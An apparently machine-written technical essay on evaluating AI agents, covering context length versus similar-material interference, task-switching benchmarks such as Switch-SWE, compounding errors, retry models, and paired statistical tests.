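| Irrelevant prose and fake codes | 6,668 tokens | 20 of 20 | record 114 | 0.58% |

The model still copied codes and added numbers about as well as before, but it lost count. It lost count much sooner with the shorter text, so length can't be the main reason. The list of codes that disrupted its counting also cut its errors in spotting duplicates to about a quarter.

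To test whether the list did more damage because it was relevant to the task, Serval replaced the list's codes with ones that never occurred in the ledger, while keeping the layout and length nearly the same. Over 200 records, the counter failed in 19 of 20 runs with either list, and at about the same point. The damage may have come from the form of the text, perhaps because the list looked so much like the ledger, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure.

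Serval prevented the counting errors by putting the correct count before each new message, with the irrelevant text still in place. With this reminder, none of 20 runs made a counting error in 200 records, compared with 15 runs without it and 19 with neutral text of the same length. A harness could provide such reminders only for values it can track reliably itself, such as the number of rows processed.

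The failure rates come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so they won't transfer to a frontier agent, but the scoring method does. An agent writing the engineering report might calculate averages correctly while losing track of which employees it has already included, and a single pass-or-fail score wouldn't show which of the two had gone wrong.

### Three histories to compare

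To separate length from similarity in one's own agent, a tester can run each task after three different histories:

| History | Example for the sales report |
|---|---|
| Empty | Only the task and its files |
| Irrelevant filler | 50,000 tokens from a finished job on travel bookings |
| Similar material from another task | 50,000 tokens from the engineering report, including its Q4 spreadsheet |

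The difference in success rate between the empty history and the filler measures the effect of length, together with any effect of having a history at all. The difference between the filler and the similar material measures what similarity adds at the same length. The sum of the two is the total effect of keeping the other task in the window. If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs with an empty history, 84% with filler and 66% with similar material, length lowers the success rate by about 6 points and similarity lowers it by another 18.

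The filler condition is necessary because even meaningless text can make a model perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that adding only whitespace lowered the performance of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Neutral filler barely affected the small model that Liu tested, so testers can't assume that either result will hold for their own model.

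The filler should also have the same form as the similar material. If one history consists of tool calls and results and the other of encyclopedia articles, the comparison mixes up the effects of form and topic. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. It asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents, either on the same topic or chosen at random. It drew the random documents from the same-topic distractors collected for other questions, so both groups had similar lengths and came from the same sources. An agent tester can likewise use the history of one job as similar material for a related task and as filler for an unrelated one.

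GPT-5-mini answered 76.3% of Luo and colleagues' questions correctly with the source document alone, 74.8% with four random documents added, and 70.7% when the four added documents were on the same topic instead. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, the gap between random and similar documents was at most 2.5 points and changed direction between the two context sizes. A test with 75 runs per condition would not detect effects this small. It helps to compare the three conditions task by task and to keep the instructions and essential facts in the same position each time.

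It can also be useful to test more than one level of similarity. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses three kinds of filler for mathematics problems: other problems with worked solutions, those same problems without solutions, and unrelated prose. For the sales report, a history of intermediate similarity might contain another department's spreadsheet with no fourth-quarter figures. If performance falls only when the history includes the second Q4 spreadsheet, the ambiguous name is the likely cause.

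Average success rates can hide interference because a history may help some runs and harm others. In one of He and colleagues' comparisons, with 2,000 pairs of answers, adding the history made 35 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.25 percentage points, although 95 answers changed. Testers should count both kinds of change and also give the other task distinctive values. If that task lists December hours as 1,947.5 and the number appears in the sales report, the tester knows where it came from, even if the overall success rate has barely changed.

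## Testing whether work on one task harms another

In the comparisons so far, the tester chose the text that came before a task. An agent with several jobs produces that text itself, and it also has to return to work it left half finished. Researchers have tested this in two ways. One is to give an agent increasingly long lists of tasks in a single session and see whether it completes a smaller share of them. This can show that agents do worse with long lists, but the decline could have many causes. The other is to run the same task twice, once alone and once with other work in between. If everything else stays the same, a lower success rate in the second run must come from the extra work.

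### CORPGEN: a longer list of tasks

Jaye and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, published CORPGEN in February 2026. They argue that an agent with dozens of open tasks faces four difficulties that an agent with one task doesn't:

- The context window fills up, because it has to hold the state of every open task.
- Information from one task contaminates reasoning about another.
- Tasks depend on each other. A report may need an analysis, which needs data from a colleague, who may first want to see a draft of the report.
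- The agent keeps having to decide what to work on next, and the decision gets harder as the list grows.

CORPGEN is a harness designed to deal with all four. A planner breaks monthly goals into six to twelve tasks a day, then breaks those tasks into single actions. Sub-agents do web research and operate applications in their own context windows. The harness saves plans, summaries and searchable notes, and loads a few of them at the start of each cycle. Once the context passes 4,000 tokens, a summariser keeps tool calls, errors and changes in task status word for word and shortens the rest. CORPGEN also stores successful runs as short demonstrations and shows the agent the ones that best match its current task.

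For the load test, Jaye and colleagues used 46 office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark whose tasks agents normally do one at a time. They put about 12, 23, 35 or all 46 of them into a single prompt. They tested three agents alone and then inside CORPGEN: UFO2, which is Microsoft's agent for Windows applications, OpenAI's computer-use-preview, and a hierarchical version of the latter. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of tasks gives these counts, in which the halves presumably stand for partial credit:

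| Agent | 12 tasks | 23 tasks | 35 tasks | 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 1 (8.3%) | 2 (8.7%) | 1.5 (4.3%) | 2 (4.3%) |
| computer-use-preview | 2 (16.7%) | 3 (13.0%) | 4 (11.4%) | 4 (8.7%) |
| Hierarchical version | 3 (25.0%) | 4 (17.4%) | 4.5 (12.9%) | 6.5 (14.1%) |
| CORPGEN with UFO2 | 1 (8.3%) | 4 (17.4%) | 4 (11.4%) | 4 (8.7%) |
| CORPGEN with computer-use-preview | 2 (16.7%) | 3 (13.0%) | 5 (14.3%) | 7.5 (16.3%) |
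| CORPGEN with hierarchical version | 3 (25.0%) | 5 (21.7%) | 7 (20.0%) | 8 (17.4%) |

Jaye and colleagues take the falling percentages in the first three rows as evidence for all four difficulties. The counts make this less convincing, because every agent completed more tasks out of 46 than out of 12. All sessions had the same six-hour limit, which allows 30 minutes per task with 12 tasks and less than 8 with 46. An agent that never confused two tasks would show the same falling percentages if it ran out of time.

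The numbers are also very small. computer-use-preview completed two of 12 tasks in its shortest session and four of 46 in its longest. If those six successes had been distributed at random among the 58 attempts, at least two would have been in the shorter session 36% of the time.

With 46 tasks, an agent completed between 1.5 and 3.5 more tasks with CORPGEN than without it. Keeping tasks apart could explain this, but so could CORPGEN's rule of giving up on a task after three failed attempts, which leaves more time for the others. Within CORPGEN, the hierarchical agent's completion rate fell from 25.0% to 17.4% as load increased, although Microsoft's announcement, *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, describes CORPGEN's rates as stable or rising with load.

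To find out which parts of the harness mattered, Jaye and colleagues started with UFO2 alone and added components one after another. The table shows how many tasks each version completed:

| Version | Excel (11) | Word (9) | PowerPoint (7) | Several applications (19) | All (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| + planning and summarising layer | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| + tools for plans and task tracking | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
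| + learning from past successes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Learning from past successes gave the largest gain, three tasks. But good demonstrations would probably help an agent with only one task too, so this gain isn't evidence that CORPGEN reduced interference. Sub-agent isolation is the part aimed most directly at interference, but no version leaves out only that part, so its own contribution is unknown.

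CORPGEN's best-known result, a 3.5-fold improvement from 4.3% to 15.2%, comes from this table and reflects an increase from two completed tasks to seven. According to the table's caption, each application had separate sessions, but Microsoft's announcement attributes the improvement to a single session with 46 tasks. In the load test, where all 46 tasks did share one session, CORPGEN with UFO2 completed four tasks and UFO2 alone completed two. The announcement also gives 16.7% and 8.7% as the scores of all three baseline agents, though only computer-use-preview had those scores.

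In a further experiment with one prompt per application, UFO2 alone completed five of the 46 tasks and CORPGEN again completed seven. UFO2 alone had earlier completed two in what seems to be nearly the same setup, and this increase of three is as large as the whole gain from learning. Swings like this are common in agents that operate software through its screen. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a model's score on the same task can change dramatically from one run to the next.

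CORPGEN offers some evidence that scoring is more accurate when the judge opens the files an agent produced. A judge that did this agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, while one that was given only action logs and screenshots agreed about 40% of the time. The comparison covered only 11 task runs, but the gap is wide, and checking the files is good practice anyway.

A better load test would score the same 12 tasks in every session, no matter how many other tasks were on the list, and give the agent time in proportion to the length of the list. The tester could then check whether scores on those 12 tasks fell as the list grew.

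### Switch-SWE: the same task with and without interruptions

Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, a benchmark from November, used the paired design. They reconstructed 200 programming tasks from the histories of 19 Python projects. Each task reaches the agent as a series of requests, and later requests add to earlier ones. If A is the task that counts towards the score and B to E are four other tasks from the same project, the two sessions might look like this:

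- Uninterrupted: A1, A2, A3, submit A
- Switched: A1, B1, C1, D1, E1, A2, B2, C2, D2, E2, A3, submit A

Task A has the same requests, time limits and hidden tests of the final code in both sessions. A typical switched session has 22 requests and returns to task A three times. The tasks share a conversation, but each has its own copy of the project's files, which prevents the kind of collision that the two sub-agents had over /tmp/t1. Each request names the copy to work in, so the agent doesn't have to guess which task the user means, as it would with "update the Q4 spreadsheet".

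The table gives the percentage of the 200 tasks that each agent solved. The last two columns split the gap by whether the interrupting tasks changed code near task A's code or far from it.

| Model and harness | Uninterrupted | Switched | Gap | Gap, near | Gap, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
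| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0 | 34.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5 | 38.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5 | 41.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Average | 45.7 | 34.2 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 14.9 |

Every agent did worse when it had to switch, by 11.5 points on average. This is much better evidence than the load test because it compares performance on the same tasks with and without switching. The models tested were also far more capable than the small ones that showed the largest losses in earlier work on task switching. They did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as better at keeping track of a request when new messages arrive, so the gap may be smaller for the newest models.

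The size of the gap depends partly on how many tasks an agent can solve without interruptions. Gemini 3.7 Flash's gap is only 6.5 points, but that is 22% of the tasks it solved when uninterrupted, the same proportion that Claude Opus 5 lost.

GLM-5.3's gap may instead be small because it did little of the interrupting work. In switched sessions, it made about 69 model calls outside its resumed work on task A. Those calls had to cover four other tasks as well as the first request and the submission for task A, yet GLM-5.3 needed about 94 calls for task A alone in an uninterrupted session. Claude Opus 5 made about 147 calls outside its resumed work on task A, more than twice its total for an uninterrupted session. Switch-SWE doesn't penalise a model for neglecting the other tasks because it scores only task A, so a builder who copies the design should score all five.

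Chang and colleagues also read individual runs and describe two kinds of error. In the first, the agent loses track of its own task. One task concerned Click, a Python library for command-line programs. The first request asked for a rule about default values that left yes/no options alone, and a later request extended the rule to defaults computed by a function. Without interruptions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used one check for both cases and passed every test. In the switched session, it treated the first part as already in place and, after the interruption, added the check only for computed defaults. It passed all 732 tests of existing behaviour but only three of the seven tests of new behaviour.

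The second kind of error is interference from other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right copy of Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, and made the repair the user had asked for. When submitting, however, it looked up the changes in all five copies and failed to produce a patch the tests could use. It had passed in the uninterrupted session.

Only the second case is clearly interference. Nothing from another task appears in the faulty Click code, so an equally long history about something else might have caused the same mistake. Chang and colleagues call both kinds of failure recurrent but don't say how often each occurred, so we can't divide the 11.5 points between them.

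### Why distant interruptions did more harm

For half of the tasks, the interrupting work changed files in a folder that task A's solution also touched. For the other half, it changed files only in other folders. The average gap was 8.1 points when the two shared a folder and 14.9 points when they didn't. This is surprising because similar material usually competes more strongly for a model's attention.

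One possible explanation is that nearby work also helps, because while fixing a neighbouring file the agent reads code and learns conventions that it needs for task A. If confusion from nearby interruptions took away 15 points and useful knowledge added 7, the gap would be 8 points, even though the interference was as strong as from distant interruptions. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work provides reusable context, but they don't claim to have shown it.

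Another possibility is that the tasks differ. Chang and colleagues used 100 tasks for the nearby condition and a different 100 for the distant one. Without interruptions, agents solved slightly more of the distant group, so those tasks weren't harder in general. They could still be easier to lose track of, for example if their later requests depended more on details of earlier ones. All seven agents had a larger gap in the distant group, but they all worked on the same tasks, so a peculiarity of those tasks could have affected all seven.

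For any single agent, the difference between the groups is 3 to 10 points, which could also easily be due to chance. The margin of error would be about ±15 points if 30% of tasks changed outcome between the two sessions.

A tester could find out whether distance matters by running the same task A once with nearby interruptions and once with distant ones. Until someone does this, it would be a mistake to schedule an agent's work by folder because of these figures.

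A smaller concern is that Chang and colleagues chose the 200 tasks partly based on earlier runs and didn't explain how they used the results. If they favoured tasks that agents had previously failed after switching, the 11.5-point figure would overstate the usual harm.

### Telling interference from a longer history

Switching tasks also makes the history longer, as the token counts show. The first three numeric columns give average tokens per session, in millions. The last two give tokens per model call, which is roughly the amount of text the model handled at each step.

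| Model | Uninterrupted | Switched, whole session | Switched, resumed work on A | Per call, uninterrupted | Per call, resumed work on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 102.0 | 25.4 | 77,000 | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.9 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 52,000 | 132,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.7 | 24.3 | 6.7 | 67,000 | 84,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.5 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 39,000 | 81,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 16.9 | 4.0 | 47,000 | 82,000 |
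| Claude Opus 5 | 3.1 | 18.2 | 5.3 | 48,000 | 73,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8.9 | 46.1 | 15.8 | 154,000 | 556,000 |

By these figures, a switched session used between 3 and 12 times as many tokens as an uninterrupted one. (Chang and colleagues give a range of 4.5 to 11.1 in their text, which doesn't match their table, so some of the values may be wrong.) Much of the increase comes from the four extra tasks. But the resumed work on task A alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as the whole uninterrupted session, usually with a similar number of model calls, because the agent was rereading the history of the other tasks at every step.

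The per-call comparison exaggerates this a little, because the resumed work leaves out the first request, when the context is shortest. Even so, Claude Opus 5 handled about 50% more text at each step, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly three times as much. A longer context can lower performance by itself. It can also trigger compaction, which may drop a requirement, or slow the agent enough to hit a request's time limit. The 11.5-point gap therefore combines the effects of saturation and interference.

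A third session for each task, using the filler condition described earlier, would separate these causes. The tester would keep the requests for task A from the switched session and replace the other tasks with a recording of finished work on an unrelated project. If the recording is as long as the work it replaces, any drop in performance from the uninterrupted session to this one comes from length and the breaks. Any further drop in the switched session comes from having unfinished tasks on the same project in the context window.

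The inserted text has to be real text that the model can see. Some researchers have instead hidden the filler from the model's attention and left a gap of the same length, to isolate the effect of length. When Liu compared the two methods on a simple retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, hidden filler lowered a small model's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible didn't lower it at all. The gap itself probably caused the drop, since models aren't trained on such gaps. Whitespace isn't a safe substitute either. About 4,000 tokens of it lowered the same model's score on a general knowledge test by 23 points, while neutral text lowered it by less than 2.

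*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used a length control of this kind in ordinary conversations. A user revealed the requirements of a task over several messages, and the model replied to each one. Li and colleagues then replayed the conversation with the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the length of the original reply. Over 264 conversations, the final score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the content of the old replies therefore helped the models, while shortening the history made almost no difference. The replies had at most 1,000 tokens each, so the result may not apply to a history of 200,000 tokens.

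A tester could also have the agent finish its share of the other four tasks first and then do task A without interruption. The window would hold much the same material, but the agent would never have to return to half-finished work. If it did as badly on task A as in the switched session, the interruptions wouldn't be the problem.

These controls are needed even when a remedy works. Chang and colleagues built the Resumption Context Manager, a module that supplies mainly the current task's history and notes, and it nearly closed the gap for the two models they tried it on. But the module both shortens the context and removes other tasks' material, so it would have helped whether the gap came from the context's length or from that material.

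### Deciding whether a gap is chance

Claude Opus 5 solved 107 of the 200 tasks uninterrupted and 83 when switched. Chang and colleagues ran each task once per condition, but an agent's results can vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the models to their least random mode didn't remove the gap. The gap would be larger with only 200 tasks.

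To judge the difference of 24 tasks, we need to know how individual tasks changed. Chang and colleagues don't publish these counts, so the numbers inside this table are invented to fit the totals:

| | Solved when switched | Failed when switched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved uninterrupted | 67 | 40 | 107 |
| Failed uninterrupted | 16 | 77 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 117 | 200 |

The agent got the same result in both conditions on 144 tasks, so these provide no evidence about which condition is better. Of the 56 tasks whose result changed, the agent solved 40 only without interruptions (losses) and 16 only when switched (wins). If switching made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to be a loss or a win. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 16, in either direction, would then occur only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

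This is McNemar's test, the usual choice for comparing two sets of pass-or-fail results on the same items. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes the exact version, which any statistics package can run as a binomial test with a probability of one half. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives an approximation that needs only a calculator. With b losses and c wins,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

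Here that is 23² / 56, or about 9.4. A value above 3.84 corresponds to a probability below 5%, the conventional threshold.

For Claude Opus 5, the conclusion doesn't depend on the invented counts. Losses exceed wins by 24 however the tasks split, so the result stays above 3.84 unless more than 137 of the 200 tasks changed outcome between sessions. Even if its success on a task in one session were unrelated to its success in the other, we would expect only about 101 changes, which gives a result of 5.2.

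GLM-5.3's gap of 6 points could be due to chance. It solved 98 of the 200 tasks uninterrupted and 86 when switched. If 56 tasks had changed outcome here too, the split would be 34 losses to 22 wins, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. The gap passes the 5% threshold only if no more than 30 tasks, or 15%, changed outcome, and the actual number may be higher. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, 53% of tasks succeeded at least once in five attempts but only 16% succeeded every time, so over a third had mixed results with nothing changed between attempts, though two attempts would disagree less often than five.

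Across all seven agents, the number of solved tasks fell from 640 to 479. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, however the wins and losses were split. Switching therefore harmed agents on these tasks, although the evidence for some individual agents is weak.

By the same test, CORPGEN's 3.5-fold improvement over UFO2 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. CORPGEN completed seven of 46 tasks and UFO2 completed two. In the best case for CORPGEN, its seven include both of UFO2's, leaving five tasks that only CORPGEN completed and none that only UFO2 completed. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so even this case is not significant.

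A builder can use the expected number of changes to plan a test. By the formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to comparisons between models, the number of tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a gap is roughly

N = 7.85 × (v − g²) / g²

where g is the gap and v the share of tasks that change, both as fractions. If 28% of tasks change, a gap of 12 points requires about 145 tasks and a gap of 6 points about 600. Pairing makes this much cheaper than testing two separate groups. Over 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically asked for a bit more than twice as many items.

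Running the uninterrupted condition twice is a useful first step. The two runs differ only by chance, so they give the builder a value for v and a sense of how large a gap chance alone can produce.

Repeating every task several times also helps, provided the builder averages each task's runs before comparing the averages task by task. Small effects take many runs to detect. According to Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the 500 tasks, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Tasks from the same project also resemble each other, so 200 tasks from 19 projects give somewhat less information than 200 unrelated ones. When Kotawala allowed for this kind of grouping in nine close comparisons between leading models, the number that the test was too small to settle rose from four to six.

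## Tracing how errors build up within one session

Even an agent with only one task accumulates its own mistakes in its context window. How much harm they do depends on whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely. The harm is easiest to calculate when early mistakes don't have this effect.

### If errors were independent

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, no step affects another, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t, which is about 37% for 100 steps at 99% reliability, as in the earlier example of hundred-row schedules. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

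H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, H is about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and 693 when each is 99.9% reliable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

Real agents break both assumptions, because they repair some of their errors and their error rate changes during a session. If an agent repairs half of its errors, its 99% reliability per step is effectively 99.5%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 61%. If it repairs none and its error rate rises from 1% in the first 50 steps to 3% in the last 50, that chance falls to 13%.

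Agents often recover from their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operated desktop software and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help, often within a few steps. They recovered from 55% of errors in the desktop tasks and 33% in the web tasks. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71% of successful runs by coding agents included a recovery from at least one error. Multiplying raw error rates therefore underestimates agents' reliability, unless errors also make further errors more likely.

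### How a mistake affects later steps

If an agent writes a wrong subtotal at step 20, every later total will be wrong even if the arithmetic is perfect. Serval tested this in the ledger task by adding 10 to the running count in one of Qwen3-8B's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong count and still hadn't corrected it 16 to 20 steps later. When the correct count appeared before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

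A single reminder worked less well. In a separate test, 15 runs received a reminder just after the model's first counting error. Five never recovered, five recovered and then went wrong again, and four recovered and stayed correct to the end. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge whether the reminder helped.

Past mistakes might also make a model more likely to make new ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

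For each turn, Sinha and colleagues checked whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so each error counted only once. Accuracy measured this way still fell as the runs grew longer.

To find out why accuracy fell over a long session, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. If every earlier answer was correct, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the session. Accuracy did drop for the smaller models, and it dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate, an effect called self-conditioning.

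Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were largely unaffected. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Another possible reason is that the harness drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn more independently. Most leading agents now reason before acting, so they are probably less prone to this kind of self-conditioning, but the evidence comes from one model family on one simple task.

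Gemma3-12B also stayed accurate for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. This works because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. An agent repairing software, however, may need a requirement from its first message, which a short window would drop.

Asking models to recheck their totals was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

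### Failed actions in realistic tasks

Sinha and colleagues also checked annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home).

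However, an agent can also fail repeatedly because the task is hard, without any influence from its history. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of a simulated robot arm in tasks with hidden traps, such as a transparent lid on a box that the agent had to fill. In 57 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt, they gave the task to up to two fresh copies with no record of the failure. In 43 of those cases, both copies failed too, although they had no earlier mistake to imitate.

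Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a controlled test on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B. They paused runs a quarter of the way through or halfway through, added failed actions and their error messages to the history, and let the model continue. The state of the simulated home and the number of remaining actions didn't change. For comparison, they added the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points:

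| Turns added | Failures, at a quarter | Neutral, at a quarter | Failures, halfway | Neutral, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The failed actions lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did, so their content did some harm. But this extra drop doesn't clearly grow from one failure to three. Most of the growth in the total drop also appears with neutral text, which we wouldn't expect if each failure made the next much more likely. Three failures in one small model may be too few to show errors compounding, though.

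The effect looks far larger in logs of runs without any intervention. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of those runs when no actions failed and in 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of the history. Much of that 33-point gap probably comes from hard tasks, which cause both more failed actions and more failed runs.

When Wang and colleagues deleted one failed turn from the history, the success rate rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points, compared with 13.6 to 20.0 points when they deleted two. But deletion also shortens the history, and the two comparisons used different sets of runs, so we can't attribute the larger gain to removing the second failure.

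### The retry model

Harnesses often let an agent try again after a whole attempt fails. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a model in which the first attempt succeeds with probability p0. After a failure, the failed attempt stays in the context window and lowers the chance of success to p1 for every later attempt. To fail K times, the agent must fail once with probability 1 − p0 and then K − 1 times with probability 1 − p1 each. Therefore

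P(success within K attempts) = p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)]

Yang applies this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified on one attempt and 81.2% within three. With p0 = 0.761, p1 = 0.113 and K = 3, the formula gives

0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − 0.887²) = 0.812

If three attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.239³ = 0.986. Yang concludes that the contamination model fits to within 0.001, while assuming independence overestimates success by 17.4 percentage points.

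Yang obtained p1 by solving the formula for the value that produces 0.812, so the close fit isn't evidence for the model. Any three-attempt result between 76.1% and 98.6% would have fitted equally well with a different p1. A test of the model would use the same p1 to predict the success rate after, say, five attempts. Verdent's description, "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", also doesn't establish that the later attempts had access to the earlier ones.

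Differences in task difficulty can produce the same two figures without any contamination. Suppose the agent has a 93.7% chance of solving each of 81.2% of the tasks on any attempt, and no chance of solving the others. It would solve 76.1% of all tasks on one attempt and 81.2% within three, even if each attempt started with an empty context window.

Yang's own data show how strong this effect can be. USEagent, another coding agent, solved 33.2% of tasks on one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh restarts, although the expected five-attempt rate would be 86.7% if attempts were independent. OpenHands solved 26.8% and 44.1%, compared with an expected 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty and treats them as a separate problem, but task difficulty could also explain Verdent's results.

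*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. GPT-5.4-mini passed 268 of 449 first attempts at repairing Python bugs, or 60%. When Ye and colleagues retried the 181 failures with the original files and the same prompt, only 29.8% passed. The success rate halved even with no failed attempts in the context window, because most of the easier bugs had passed the first time and weren't retried.

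They also retried each failure with four kinds of information about the first attempt. Across all five retries, 63 failures were never solved and 17 were solved every time. If every failure had been equally hard, we'd expect about 19 to be never solved and 1 to be solved every time.

Yang also derives an optimal number of steps per attempt, T*, for a total budget of B steps. The derivation approximates the probability of failure by

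g(T) = (1 − ε0)^T × (1 − ε1)^(B/T)

where ε0 and ε1 are the error rates per step before and after a failed attempt. With a = ln(1/(1 − ε0)) and b = ln(1/(1 − ε1)), the logarithm of g is −aT − bB/T. Its slope is zero at T* = √(Bb/a). The second derivative there is −2bB/T³, which is negative, so g is at its maximum. Yang gives the second derivative a plus sign and concludes that T* minimises failure. In fact, it maximises the expression that Yang wants to minimise.

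That expression also differs from the model's failure probability, which is (1 − p0)(1 − p1)^(K−1). For Verdent, Yang assumes eight steps per attempt and calculates error rates of 3.4% and 23.9% per step. With a budget of 24 steps, the optimal attempt length under the theorem is about 14 steps. By the retry formula, however, two attempts of 12 steps succeed 67% of the time and three attempts of eight steps succeed 81%. Shorter attempts always look better in this model because it treats a shorter task as an equally good result, so builders can't use it to decide how to divide up real work.

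### What a clean restart discards

Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. This follows from the assumption that p1 is lower than p0 only because of the failed attempt's record, which rules out the possibility that the agent learns anything from that record.

In Ye and colleagues' test, retries succeeded 39.2% of the time when the model was given a transcript of the failed attempt, and 29.8% of the time without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to +18.9 points, so the transcript is unlikely to do much harm. With the transcript, 14% of retries ended without any change to the code, compared with 31% of plain retries. Retries with a short lesson written by the model succeeded 37.2% of the time, about as often as those with the transcript.

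Of the 71 successful retries with a transcript, 11 failed other tests that the reference repair passed, compared with only 3 of the 54 successful plain retries. This may be because the transcript showed the agent which tests it had failed. The counts are small, but they're a good reason to run the full test suite after a retry.

Xie and colleagues found a much larger benefit from keeping the history. Within three attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 86% of cases with its history and 62% when each retry started with a fresh agent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 79% and 58%. They also varied what Opus 5.5 could see after 57 failed first attempts:

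| Information from earlier attempts | Recovered within three attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 57 |
| Camera images | 22 of 57 |
| Images, robot status and the result | 29 of 57 |
| Full history, including commands and reasoning | 36 of 57 |

The model did best when all of its failed commands and mistaken reasoning stayed in its context, although the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. These tasks favour keeping the history because Xie and colleagues designed them so that the obvious first strategy fails. An agent that failed through bad luck would have less to learn from its history. Even so, clearing the context is clearly not always the best choice.

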